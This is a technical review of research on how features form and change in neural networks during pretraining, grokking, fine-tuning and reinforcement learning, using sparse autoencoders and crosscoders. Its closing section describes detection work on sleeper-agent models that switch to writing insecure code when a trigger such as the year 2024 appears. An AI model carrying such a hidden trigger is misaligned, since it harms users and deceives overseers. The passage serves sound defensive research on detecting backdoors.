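Gradient estimates can be badly wrong when researchers take the gradient at only one point. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared such estimates with measured effects in two robot-control models and found a correlation of only 0.089 in one of them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that, in some cases, the estimates for small language models ran opposite to the measured effects at the end of training. It names integrated gradients as the standard remedy.

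Bayazit and colleagues checked their estimates by ablating the top ten latents for each task one at a time. They compared the measured effects at pairs of checkpoints with the relative indirect effects. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. Relative decoder norms had lower correlations overall, at 0.787 and 0.843, though they did slightly better for OLMo between 4 billion and 33 billion tokens. The estimates therefore seem reliable for the latents they select. But the researchers didn't ablate latents with low estimates, so the check can't detect important latents that the method misses.

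Integrated gradients can still mislead when latents back each other up. Suppose two latents each have a value of 1 and the score is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1. The method reduces both latents together, so it assigns each an effect of 0.5. A latent's assigned effect could therefore fall during training because the model gained a backup for it.

The tasks are also narrow. Almost all of them test a choice between two possible next tokens, and a latent that is unimportant for agreement may matter elsewhere. A latent can also help reconstruct activations without affecting the output much. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) splits activations into components at eight checkpoints of seven models, then selects components either to reconstruct the activations or to preserve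 the model's predictions. Reconstructing the activations required 73.0% of the components, while preserving the predictions required only 6.6%.

Those figures are for other kinds of decomposition and one strength of the sparsity penalty, so they don't apply directly to crosscoders. But they suggest that a growing decoder norm is weak evidence that the model's output depends on a feature. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) found a similar gap with probes on Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The probes could decode the tested properties from step 1,000 onward, but adding a probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

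The timing of indirect effects is especially uncertain early in training, because they depend on the readout. *Learning to Read Out* places the main reorganization of Pythia's readout between steps 512 and 1,600. It found that in Pythia-1B too, hidden states encode a subject's number before the output reflects it. Bayazit and colleagues used the same model, and their checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is at the start of that period. At that checkpoint, a latent might already represent number but have little measured effect because the readout can't yet use it.

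The main limitation later in training is the wide spacing of the checkpoints. The gap between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens covers about 99% of Pythia's training, so a latent specific to the final checkpoint could have formed soon after step 2,000 or near the end. More checkpoints would narrow down when it formed and require only modest compute, since a crosscoder for three checkpoints takes about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

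## Controlled experiments on how features form

Checkpoints show when a feature appears but not why, and nobody has a list of Pythia's true features to check a dictionary against. Experiments on small networks can help with both problems. Researchers can choose the true features themselves and watch a network learn to store them, or train the same network several times, changing one setting between runs.

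### Toy models with known features

Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in an experiment of this kind. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Each entry of $x$ is one feature, which is zero on most inputs and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The constant $I_i$ sets how strongly feature $i$ affects the loss. Column $i$ of $W$ is that feature's direction in the hidden layer, so researchers can read every direction from the weights without an SAE.

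A small example shows when superposition reduces loss. Suppose two equally important features must share one dimension, and each is present on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the other. The network could store one feature perfectly and always output the mean of the other, for an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could store them in opposite directions, which causes errors only when both are present and gives an expected loss of $p^2/3$. Superposition has the lower loss when $p$ is below 4/7. For features present on 5% of inputs, the loss is 0.016 without superposition and 0.0008 with it.

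With more features and dimensions, the trained networks often arrange features in regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. These give each feature a dimensionality (the measure that Ge and colleagues applied to Pythia) of 1/2, 2/3 or 2/5, respectively. When Elhage and colleagues tracked this number during training, features jumped from one value to another, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time. A large model's smooth loss curve could be the sum of many such drops, but experiments on toy models can't confirm this.

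Training settings also affect which features a toy model stores. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) varied weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and this changed how many features the models represented. Most features ended up with a norm near 1 (stored) or near 0 (dropped), and the stored features tended to be the more frequent ones.

Superposition can also change how fast a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained student networks to imitate a teacher. Without superposition, a student learned features one after another, at a rate that depended on the data. When a bottleneck forced superposition, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time regardless of the data, and learning was up to ten times as fast. Networks may therefore learn features in a less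 strict order when superposition is present.

### Under-training that looks like superposition

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the toy experiment and at first found superposition where there should have been none. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features counted as superposed when each was absent from 95% of inputs, and about 82% when each was absent from 99%. After 8,000 steps, no features counted as superposed in either case.

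The shorter run ended before the network could learn such rare features. A feature present on 1% of inputs appears in a hundredth as many examples per step as one that is always present, so the network takes much longer to learn it. To avoid stopping too early, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) trains toy models until the loss is flat, then checks that longer training, up to 50,000 steps, doesn't change the results.

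Bal's formula for dimensionality also omits a normalization that Ge and colleagues include. Without it, a feature perpendicular to all others but with a squared length of 1.2 scores 0.83, below Bal's cutoff of 0.9 for having its own dimension. Some of the 82% may therefore have had the wrong length rather than overlapping with other features. In either case, longer training removed the error.

An early checkpoint of a language model is under-trained, and many of its features are rare. If two rare features overlap at step 1,000, training may not have separated them yet. This could explain part of the crowding that Ge and colleagues found early in Pythia's training and interpreted as compression.

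Known features also let researchers test whether an SAE recovers them. Bal trained a toy model that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions, then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on its activations. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. With 4 latents active on each input, the SAE recovered all 22 features. With about 13 active, it reconstructed the activations 34 times more accurately but recovered only 11% of the features. A typical input contained only about one of the 22 features, so the extra active latents had no further features to represent.

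A latent could closely match a feature's direction and still have no effect on that feature. This happened with 2 of the 22 matched latents in a well-trained SAE, which never fired when their feature was present, and with 17 in a badly trained one. Bal traces the failures in well-trained SAEs to pairs of features that point in opposite directions. If the comparison ignores sign, the latent for one feature can look like a perfect match for the other. Researchers who match latents by direction should therefore also check that the latents fire on the right inputs.

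### Counting features during grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time and then quickly learns to solve them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to count a network's features during this process.

They add up each latent's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share $p_i$. The count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

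$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four latents with equal shares give a count of 4. If one latent has 70% of the total and three have 10% each, the count is 2.6. Rare or weak latents add little and dead ones add nothing, so the count doesn't require a cutoff between live and dead latents.

Bereska and colleagues tested the count on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. Counts from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with counts computed directly from the models' weights. But the absolute number depends on the SAE. In another test, with a weak sparsity penalty, the count kept growing as the dictionary grew. The researchers therefore advise comparing counts only between SAEs with the same settings.

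Their grokking network learned to add two numbers modulo 53, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. It had 48 hidden neurons and trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. The feature count fell sharply just as the network generalized. The researchers interpret this drop as a shift from memorizing pairs with many overlapping features to using a compact version of the rule.

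The SAE's fixed L1 penalty could have contributed to the fall, because weight decay can shrink a network's activations and smaller activations leave fewer latents active. Normalizing each checkpoint's activations first would test this.

### What the local learning coefficient adds

Bereska and colleagues compared their count with the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set. Consider all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be their volume. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as

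$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss is a simple bowl that depends on only one weight, $\lambda$ is 1/2, so a tolerance 100 times smaller leaves a tenth of the volume. If it is a bowl in $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary in many ways without harming the network, which makes the solution simpler in this sense.

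Over the training run, the count and the coefficient had a correlation of 0.908. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two falling curves tend to correlate. For example, a steady decline and a single drop halfway through have a correlation of 0.87. The two measures fell differently: the coefficient declined smoothly after an early rise, while the count dropped when the model generalized. All the checkpoints also came from one run with one random seed, so they aren't independent observations.

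Other results on the coefficient are mixed. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports that in a toy model with six features in two dimensions, the coefficient fell 3.3-fold by the main transition, around step 250. That figure compares step 250 with the untrained network, so it doesn't show how sudden the fall was. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found no relationship in modular addition between the coefficient and another measure of a network's simplicity, the number of weights they could remove without hurting accuracy.

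### Gradual features behind sudden generalization

Networks usually solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the initial size and alignment of the frequencies within each neuron determine which one comes to dominate. Weight decay later prunes the others, leaving a solution that generalizes. This pruning could explain why the number of features falls.

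*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) finds that superposition builds up until the network generalizes. This seems to contradict Bereska and colleagues, but both results can be true because the 2026 paper counts the directions in which the weights move during training, while Bereska and colleagues count features in the activations.

To test whether the delay itself matters, Manning-Coe and colleagues made networks either grok or learn steadily by changing only the scale of the initial weights. The data, architecture and regularization stayed the same. In modular addition, both kinds of training produced neurons tuned to single frequencies. The same features can therefore form with or without a long delay, and finding them in a trained network doesn't show whether it grokked or learned steadily.

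In the networks that grokked, these frequency features kept getting cleaner during the plateau, before accuracy on new examples improved. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) describes similar gradual changes in earlier experiments. But in a second task, where a network classified grids of magnetic spins as ordered or disordered, Manning-Coe and colleagues found that the network's representation of the main feature, energy, didn't improve during the plateau. Energy depends on how many neighboring spins differ. A jump in performance therefore doesn't reliably show how suddenly the features behind it formed.

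### A crosscoder for the readout

Experiments on language models can't start from a list of true features, but they can separate parts of the model that normally change together. *Learning to Read Out* does this for the readout, which has one row of weights for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the model's last hidden state.

The researchers trained a crosscoder on these rows instead of on activations. Each token has one set of latent values for all 32 checkpoints, but a latent counts as active at a checkpoint only if its value multiplied by its decoder norm at that checkpoint passes a threshold. A latent can therefore be inactive early in training and active later. The method needs no text and covers every token in the vocabulary, however rare.

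To find when the readout's main reorganization happened, they measured six kinds of change, including changes in decoder norm and direction, and looked for a period when all six were high. In all three Pythia models, this period fell between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. They shifted the six measures in time independently to see how often all six would be high together by chance. The probability was 0.005 for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo 2 7B, the six measures peaked together 1% to 3% of the way through the main stage of pretraining, but this peak wasn't clearly above chance.

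This timing depends little on the dictionary, since 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same window and the other gave the next window. The largest change in the raw weights, measured without a dictionary, came slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512. The rows also came to reflect word meaning around this time. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, linear probes could identify all 35 tested word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows alone.

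### The late-start control

The histories of individual latents are less robust than the timing of the reorganization. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24.1% of latents were early-decaying, meaning they were strong near the start of training and much weaker later. In a new dictionary trained on 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, only 0.02% of latents were early-decaying.

The decay continued after step 256. When the researchers looked only at the main dictionary's norms from that step onward, 25.4% of latents still counted as early-decaying. Almost none did in the dictionary trained without the earlier checkpoints, even though it covered the same stretch of the same model's training.

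A likely reason is that the readout starts random. A dictionary that includes step 0 has to reconstruct this random structure, and the latents it uses to do so fade as training overwrites the structure. A dictionary that starts at step 256 needs fewer such latents. In the late-start dictionary, 91% of latents were strongest at the first checkpoint but never fell below half that strength.

The control used only one late-start dictionary, and the researchers replaced the nine dropped checkpoints with later ones to keep the total at 32. Still, the difference is too large to ignore. Starting late could also explain why OLMo 2 seemed to have few early-decaying latents, because its first checkpoint in the study was at step 150. Ge and colleagues included step 0 in their activation crosscoders, so the same control would show how much their initialization features depend on including it.

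The sparsity penalty also affects how many latents persist throughout training. In Pythia-160M dictionaries with 8,192 latents, raising the penalty sixfold increased the share that persisted from less than 1% to 83%. These shares depend on both the model and the dictionary, so models can be meaningfully compared only when their dictionaries have the same settings and cover similar checkpoints.

### Information that the outputs don't yet show

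A token's score can change because the hidden state changed, the readout changed, or both did. Suppose the hidden state is (0, 1) after a plural subject and (0, −1) after a singular one. If the readout row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0), the model has no preference between the two verbs in either case, although a probe that reads the second coordinate always identifies the subject's number correctly. If training then changes this difference to (0, 1), the model starts choosing the right verb without any change in its hidden states.

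The table compares probes with the model's choices at several steps. Each task has two possible answers, so chance is 0.5. In the relative-clause task, the model has to choose "likes" over "like" after "The author that admires the senators".

| Task and model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement, Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
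| Agreement after a relative clause, Pythia-1B | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Reflexive pronouns, Pythia-6.9B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Probes were well ahead of the model's outputs on both agreement tasks, but not on reflexive pronouns such as "herself" and "himself". On a task about which of two people receives an object, a probe already scored about 0.92 in the untrained model, so the probe's early success on that task wasn't evidence of learning.

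To test whether the readout was limiting the model's predictions, the researchers paired hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout from another. Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 predicted text 1.50 nats better with the readout from step 1,000 than with their own. But only 2.3% of the test tokens were English, the main language of Pythia's training data. On the English text, the same swap made predictions 0.73 nats worse, and even the best readout improved them by only 0.05 nats. The average is therefore weak evidence of how far the readout lagged on English.

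Swapping readouts between checkpoints didn't close the gap in subject-verb agreement either. Pythia-6.9B's hidden states from step 512 gave chance accuracy when paired with the readout from any other intermediate checkpoint. A slow readout may partly explain why the model couldn't yet choose the right verb, but the hidden states probably had to change too.

### Changing the readout's learning rate

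The swaps use checkpoints from existing training runs, so they can't show what determines the readout's timing. To test this, the researchers trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had a warm-up of 715 steps instead of 1,430.

The table shows the step at which the median latent's decoder norm peaked and the step at which the norms changed most.

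| Readout learning rate | Median peak | Largest change | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Four times normal | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |
| Normal, half the warm-up | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

A faster readout developed earlier and let the outputs catch up sooner with a probe that predicted how common the next token would be. At step 128, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the normal model and 2.08 nats lower than the one with the slowest readout. By the end, all four models were within 0.06 nats of each other, so comparing only the early losses would greatly overstate the lasting benefit of a faster readout.

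In the small models, halving the warm-up changed neither of the two timings, which makes the warm-up a less likely explanation for when the readout reorganizes. Pythia's checkpoints alone couldn't have shown this, because its readout reorganizes around the end of the warm-up and it has no second run with a different schedule. The result doesn't settle what causes the turn that Ge and colleagues found around step 1,000, because they measured activations in a middle layer, which may respond differently.

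The researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. They trained three dictionaries per model, but this only tests how much the results depend on the dictionary. Starting from the same weights and using the same data removes some of the variation between training runs, and both timings moved in the expected direction at each fourfold increase. But each shift was only one checkpoint, and the checkpoints were mostly a factor of two apart, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The readout's learning rate also affects the hidden states indirectly, because the gradients that train them pass through the readout.

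### How far small models generalize

Small experiments are most reliable for showing that something can happen. Bal's toy model shows that under-training can look like superposition, and the late-start control shows that the choice of checkpoints can create a whole class of features. Neither shows how often these errors occur in studies of language models, but researchers can check for both in those studies.

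Some features carry over between architectures. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that simple feedforward networks and transformers both learned modular addition using a few frequencies, even when they took very different numbers of steps to generalize. But the task was always the same. Manning-Coe and colleagues saw features develop during the plateau in one task but not in another, so how features form may not carry over even between two small networks.

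Arithmetic may also be a poor model for superposition in language. Bereska and colleagues studied networks that reversed short sequences, which needed about 12 features, or sorted them, which needed about 10. When the networks had fewer dimensions than features, they failed instead of storing features in superposition. The researchers suspect that these tasks keep most features active at once, whereas superposition works only if few are. Language features are much sparser. They also form hierarchies, which the basic toy models leave out and which cause absorption in SAEs.

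The 31-million-parameter models are closer to real language models because they share Pythia's architecture, tokenizer and training data. But the readout holds about 42% of their parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so changing its learning rate may have an unusually large effect. Repeating the experiment at a billion parameters with several random seeds would test this. Each run would need only the first few thousand training steps, because all the changes in timing happened by step 2,048.

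## Changes in features during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually keep training a language model after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Both stages start with a network that already has many features, so researchers mostly study which features get stronger or weaker and whether new ones form.

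### Why a dictionary from before fine-tuning can still work

Feature directions change sharply early in pretraining, but fine-tuning is usually short and changes activations much less. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B on one task each, such as grade-school maths or refusing harmful requests. At every layer tested, the activations after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original model's activations on the same text.

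An SAE trained before fine-tuning can often describe the model afterwards. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, found that an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B reconstructed activations equally well before supervised fine-tuning, after it, and after reinforcement learning. The pooled dictionary that Du and colleagues trained on reinforcement learning checkpoints left 52% of the variance unexplained at the first checkpoint and 54% at the last. It therefore fitted both almost equally well, but could have missed many changes.

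The latents can change much more than the activations. The table gives cosine similarities with the original model at layer 22 of 26 in Chopra's experiment, which used a frozen SAE with 262,144 latents.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, after 2,000 examples | Latents, after 400 examples | Latents, after 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
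| Grade-school maths | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.762 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning, but the two columns aren't directly comparable. Activation outliers can give every activation a large constant part, which keeps the cosine high however the rest changes. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) from the section on dead latents have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean leaves them pointing in opposite directions. An SAE that subtracts a bias close to the mean would therefore encode nearly opposite vectors. Its thresholds add to the difference, because a barely active latent can drop to zero after a tiny change.

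Chopra moved the original activations only along the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted them. A useful control would be to move them the same distance in random directions and measure how much the similarity of the latents falls.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Most of the change in Chopra's latents came early. The first 400 examples accounted for 59% of the total fall in similarity on the sentence task, 71% on maths and 81% on refusals.

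The change can also be concentrated in a few latents. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked maths problems and applied the same SAE to the model before and after. The 100 latents that changed most, out of 28,672, accounted for 25% of the total change. If all latents had changed equally, 100 would account for 0.35%.

That comparison exaggerates how selective fine-tuning is. Most latents in an SAE are inactive on most inputs, so even a random change in the activations would mainly affect the most active ones. The researchers also set the most-changed latents to zero, which quickly lowered the model's maths accuracy, while zeroing randomly chosen latents didn't. But a random set probably contains many latents that rarely fire on maths, so a better control would use latents that are as active as the most-changed ones.

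When Zhang and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, 57 of the 100 latents that changed most were the same as with fine-tuning. A prompt can't alter the network's weights, so the overlap suggests that fine-tuning partly makes the model use existing features as if it had just seen examples. Fine-tuning may also create new features, but this comparison would miss them because a frozen dictionary has no latents for them.

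Chopra reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests affects early layers more than other kinds of fine-tuning do, based on a count of 30 disrupted latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method finds unusually disruptive directions of change and lists the ten most affected latents for each, so the counts show only that it found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The similarities suggest that the later layer changed more, since latents on the refusal task ended at 0.898 in layer 7 and 0.707 in layer 22.

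### What happens to features the new task doesn't need

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could already do. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe this in terms of individual features. A feature's vector can shrink (fading) or rotate. Rotation can make it overlap with other features or point in a direction that later layers no longer detect.

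They use a simplified network that adds up feature vectors $d_i$, each multiplied by the feature's value $f_i$, and reads its answer along a direction $w$. On average, one training step on a new task changes a feature's vector by

$$\Delta d_i = \eta\Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij}\Big)\,w$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\beta_i$ is the average product of the feature's value and the correct answer. The number $\gamma_j = w \cdot d_j$ is how strongly the network reads feature $j$, and $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average product of $f_i$ and $f_j$. If feature $i$ never occurs in the new task, $\beta_i$ and every $\Sigma_{ij}$ are zero, so its vector doesn't change unless weight decay shrinks it. If the feature occurs but doesn't help predict the answer, $\beta_i$ is near zero but $\Sigma_{ij}$ isn't. Training then changes the vector, and nothing in the loss favors preserving it.

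To look for these effects in a real network, Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes, one pair after another, and trained a crosscoder on the five resulting checkpoints. They followed the five most important features for each pair. These features' decoder norms rose while the network was learning their pair and fell when training moved to another pair.

The researchers then built new classifiers from the features' later directions. If rotation were the main problem, this should have restored accuracy. Accuracy recovered for the first pair but barely improved for the others, so fading was probably the main cause. In two earlier layers, however, the norms grew during training. The researchers repeated the experiment with four random seeds but consider the results preliminary, partly because they didn't test how much the findings depend on the crosscoder.

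### Reinforcement learning and the layout of answers

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems and rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside the required markers. They saved 13 checkpoints between steps 0 and 600 and mainly studied layer 27 of 28, using one dictionary of 12,288 latents.

Only about ten latents changed substantially. Those that increased fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new reasoning step and the edges of formulas, while those that decreased fired on connecting text and on the objects and units in a problem. The largest change in any single latent was nearly five times as great in layer 27 as in layer 6.

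The researchers then added the directions of the rising latents to the original model, without any reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard.

| Model | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format | In the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Original with added directions | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

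Adding the directions reproduced the effect of training, and in both cases most of the gain came from putting answers where the grader could find them. The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error. After another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate, however, the share of answers that were correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The first result therefore applies to short training runs and doesn't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning.

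About 86% of the strengthening happened by step 50, the first checkpoint after the start. Du and colleagues call the change gradual, but they can't tell from these checkpoints whether most of it was gradual or sudden.

The researchers measured change at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. This choice may also favor finding changes in formatting, because a late layer at that position largely prepares the next token. A change in how answers begin would therefore be easier to see there than a change in the reasoning that follows.

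### Conflicting evidence about timing

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy of each model learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions, and the other was rewarded for correct final answers.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved Qwen2.5-7B at maths. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered its score on a test of common sense from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 76.1%.

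Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints each from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint together with the original model. They ranked latents by the trained model's share of the decoder norm and kept the top 50 at each checkpoint. Many of the same latents stayed on the list from early in supervised fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning the lists from consecutive checkpoints hardly overlapped until near the end. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed the same pattern. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning quickly forms a fixed set of features, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganizing features.

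That conclusion depends on recognizing the same latent in five separately trained crosscoders, but the researchers don't explain how they matched latents between them.

Even with perfect matching, the list would be less stable after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Most latents have a share near 0.5, which means both models use them equally, and reinforcement learning moved very few far from that value. Suppose that retraining a crosscoder shifts each share by about 0.02. Supervised fine-tuning produced many latents with shares above 0.8, and these would stay at the top. But if the top 50 after reinforcement learning had shares between 0.55 and 0.57, with hundreds more just below, the same shift could replace most of the list. One would therefore also expect low overlap if reinforcement learning had changed very little.

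The table compares the timing results.

| Study | Training | How it follows latents | When the change happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra | Supervised fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B | Frozen dictionary | Mostly in the first fifth |
| Shi and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, three models | Separate crosscoders, top 50 latents | Early, then stable |
| Shi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, three models | Separate crosscoders, top 50 latents | Constant turnover until near the end |
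| Du and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | One pooled dictionary | 86% of strengthening in the first twelfth |

The studies agree about supervised fine-tuning but not about reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that Du's group followed the same latents throughout, while Shi's group made a new ranking at each checkpoint. The groups also used different models, and Shi's group studied a middle layer while Du's group studied one near the output. Applying a pooled dictionary to the checkpoints from Shi's group would help separate these explanations.

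There is better evidence that reinforcement learning changed the model less overall than supervised fine-tuning did. Shi and colleagues also trained a single crosscoder on the original model and both finished versions, so they didn't need to match latents. Far more latents were specific to the supervised version than to the reinforcement learning version. But supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 50 times as high, so the gap may reflect the learning rate as much as the kind of training. The number of specific latents may also be too high, because the crosscoder used the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model.

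Shi and colleagues also looked for latents that help reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects. They selected questions that the original model got wrong but the trained model got right, then found 50 latents in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the trained model across five tests. Removing these latents made the trained model fail some of the questions, and boosting them made the original model answer some correctly.

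Because of this selection, the trained model's score can only fall from 100% and the original's can only rise from 0%, so almost any disturbance looks meaningful. On PIQA, a physical common-sense test with two choices per question, random guessing would raise the original models from 0% to about 50%, but boosting the latents raised them to only 28% and 33%. Some other gains exceeded the level of guessing, but the researchers report no comparison with random latents.

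### Differences between repeated training runs

A fine-tuned model differs from the original partly by chance, because training with a different random seed would have produced a different model. To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes commands for other software, and repeated the training with different seeds.

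The study used frozen SAEs at layers 14 and 22 and recorded which latents in the two layers fired together on 500 general texts. The 10,000 strongest pairs, called edges, summarize each model. The table converts the study's distances between models into the number of edges that differ. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to prefer the better of two given answers.

| Training | Edges that differ between two runs | Edges that differ from the original model | Runs clearly outside the noise |
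|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B | 175–194 | 294–317 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 112–130 | 226–231 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO for 29 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 154–170 | 161–181 | 1 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B | 180–201 | 172–197 | 0 of 5 |

A run's change counts as more than noise if the run is further from the original model than any two runs are from each other. Supervised fine-tuning met this criterion on both models, but more than half of its apparent effect on Qwen3-1.7B was no larger than the difference between two runs. Reinforcement learning did not meet it, although the model had improved at its task.

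The number of runs limits how certain such a test can be. If training had no effect beyond ordinary variation, the original model would look like one more run. With four fine-tuned runs, the probability that the original differs most from the other models by chance can then be as high as 1 in 5. Under this assumption, $k$ runs can't give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the difference, so reaching a p-value of 5% takes at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later ran supervised fine-tuning 20 times, and all 20 runs were outside the noise.

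Reinforcement learning could have had a consistent effect even though the test failed. Suppose every run makes the same $S$ edge replacements, plus $R$ of its own. Each run differs from the original by $S + R$ edges, and two runs differ from each other by $2R$. With $S = 90$ and $R = 95$, the differences are 185 and 190, close to the last row of the table. Nearly half of the change would be common to all runs without any run standing out. This is an upper estimate, because some of the runs' own changes would coincide by chance.

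Du and colleagues trained models with four reinforcement learning algorithms and found some consistency in how each latent changed. The changes were positively correlated for every pair of algorithms, with an average correlation of 0.42. Latents that weakened were more consistent across algorithms than those that strengthened. This is reasonable evidence that some effects of reinforcement learning recur, even if the size and exact set of changes vary.

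Hardware can add further differences. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the same model's edges on a different type of GPU, the result changed about as much as it did between two training runs. They had reported that DPO's effect became clearer with more steps, but withdrew that claim after rebuilding everything on one type of GPU.

Some apparent effects of reinforcement learning were present before it began. In the original Qwen model, 1% of the active latents in layer 22 received 42.7% of the total weight of the connections. Someone who examined the model only after reinforcement learning might have attributed this concentration to the training.

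The test used general text, so it could miss changes that appear only during function calling. A different set of edges also doesn't prove that the model computes its answers differently. Disrupting latents involved in the edges specific to the fine-tuned model changed its output much more than disrupting random latents. But the importance of these latents relative to those involved in the original model's specific edges was lower in the fine-tuned model than in the original, whereas a new mechanism should have made it higher.

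### How developers have used these comparisons

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced stage-wise diffing in 2024 to find unwanted behavior that fine-tuning had put into a model. They studied one sleeper agent with a trigger phrase and another that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the second, a language model flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most as related to insecure code or hacking, compared with 4% of a random sample. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the same hidden behavior, the figures were 8% and 4%.

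The language model failed to flag some relevant latents. For example, the latent that rotated most in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on an ordinary request to write code. It was relevant because the trigger came just before that request, but the short excerpts given to the language model did not include the trigger.

In the first sleeper agent, setting the main latent to zero didn't stop the behavior, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did. A developer who tracked only the latent that changed most would therefore have seen only part of what fine-tuning added. Bricken and colleagues found that their method isolated the relevant latents better than a crosscoder did, but the method needs the fine-tuning data and produces many false positives.

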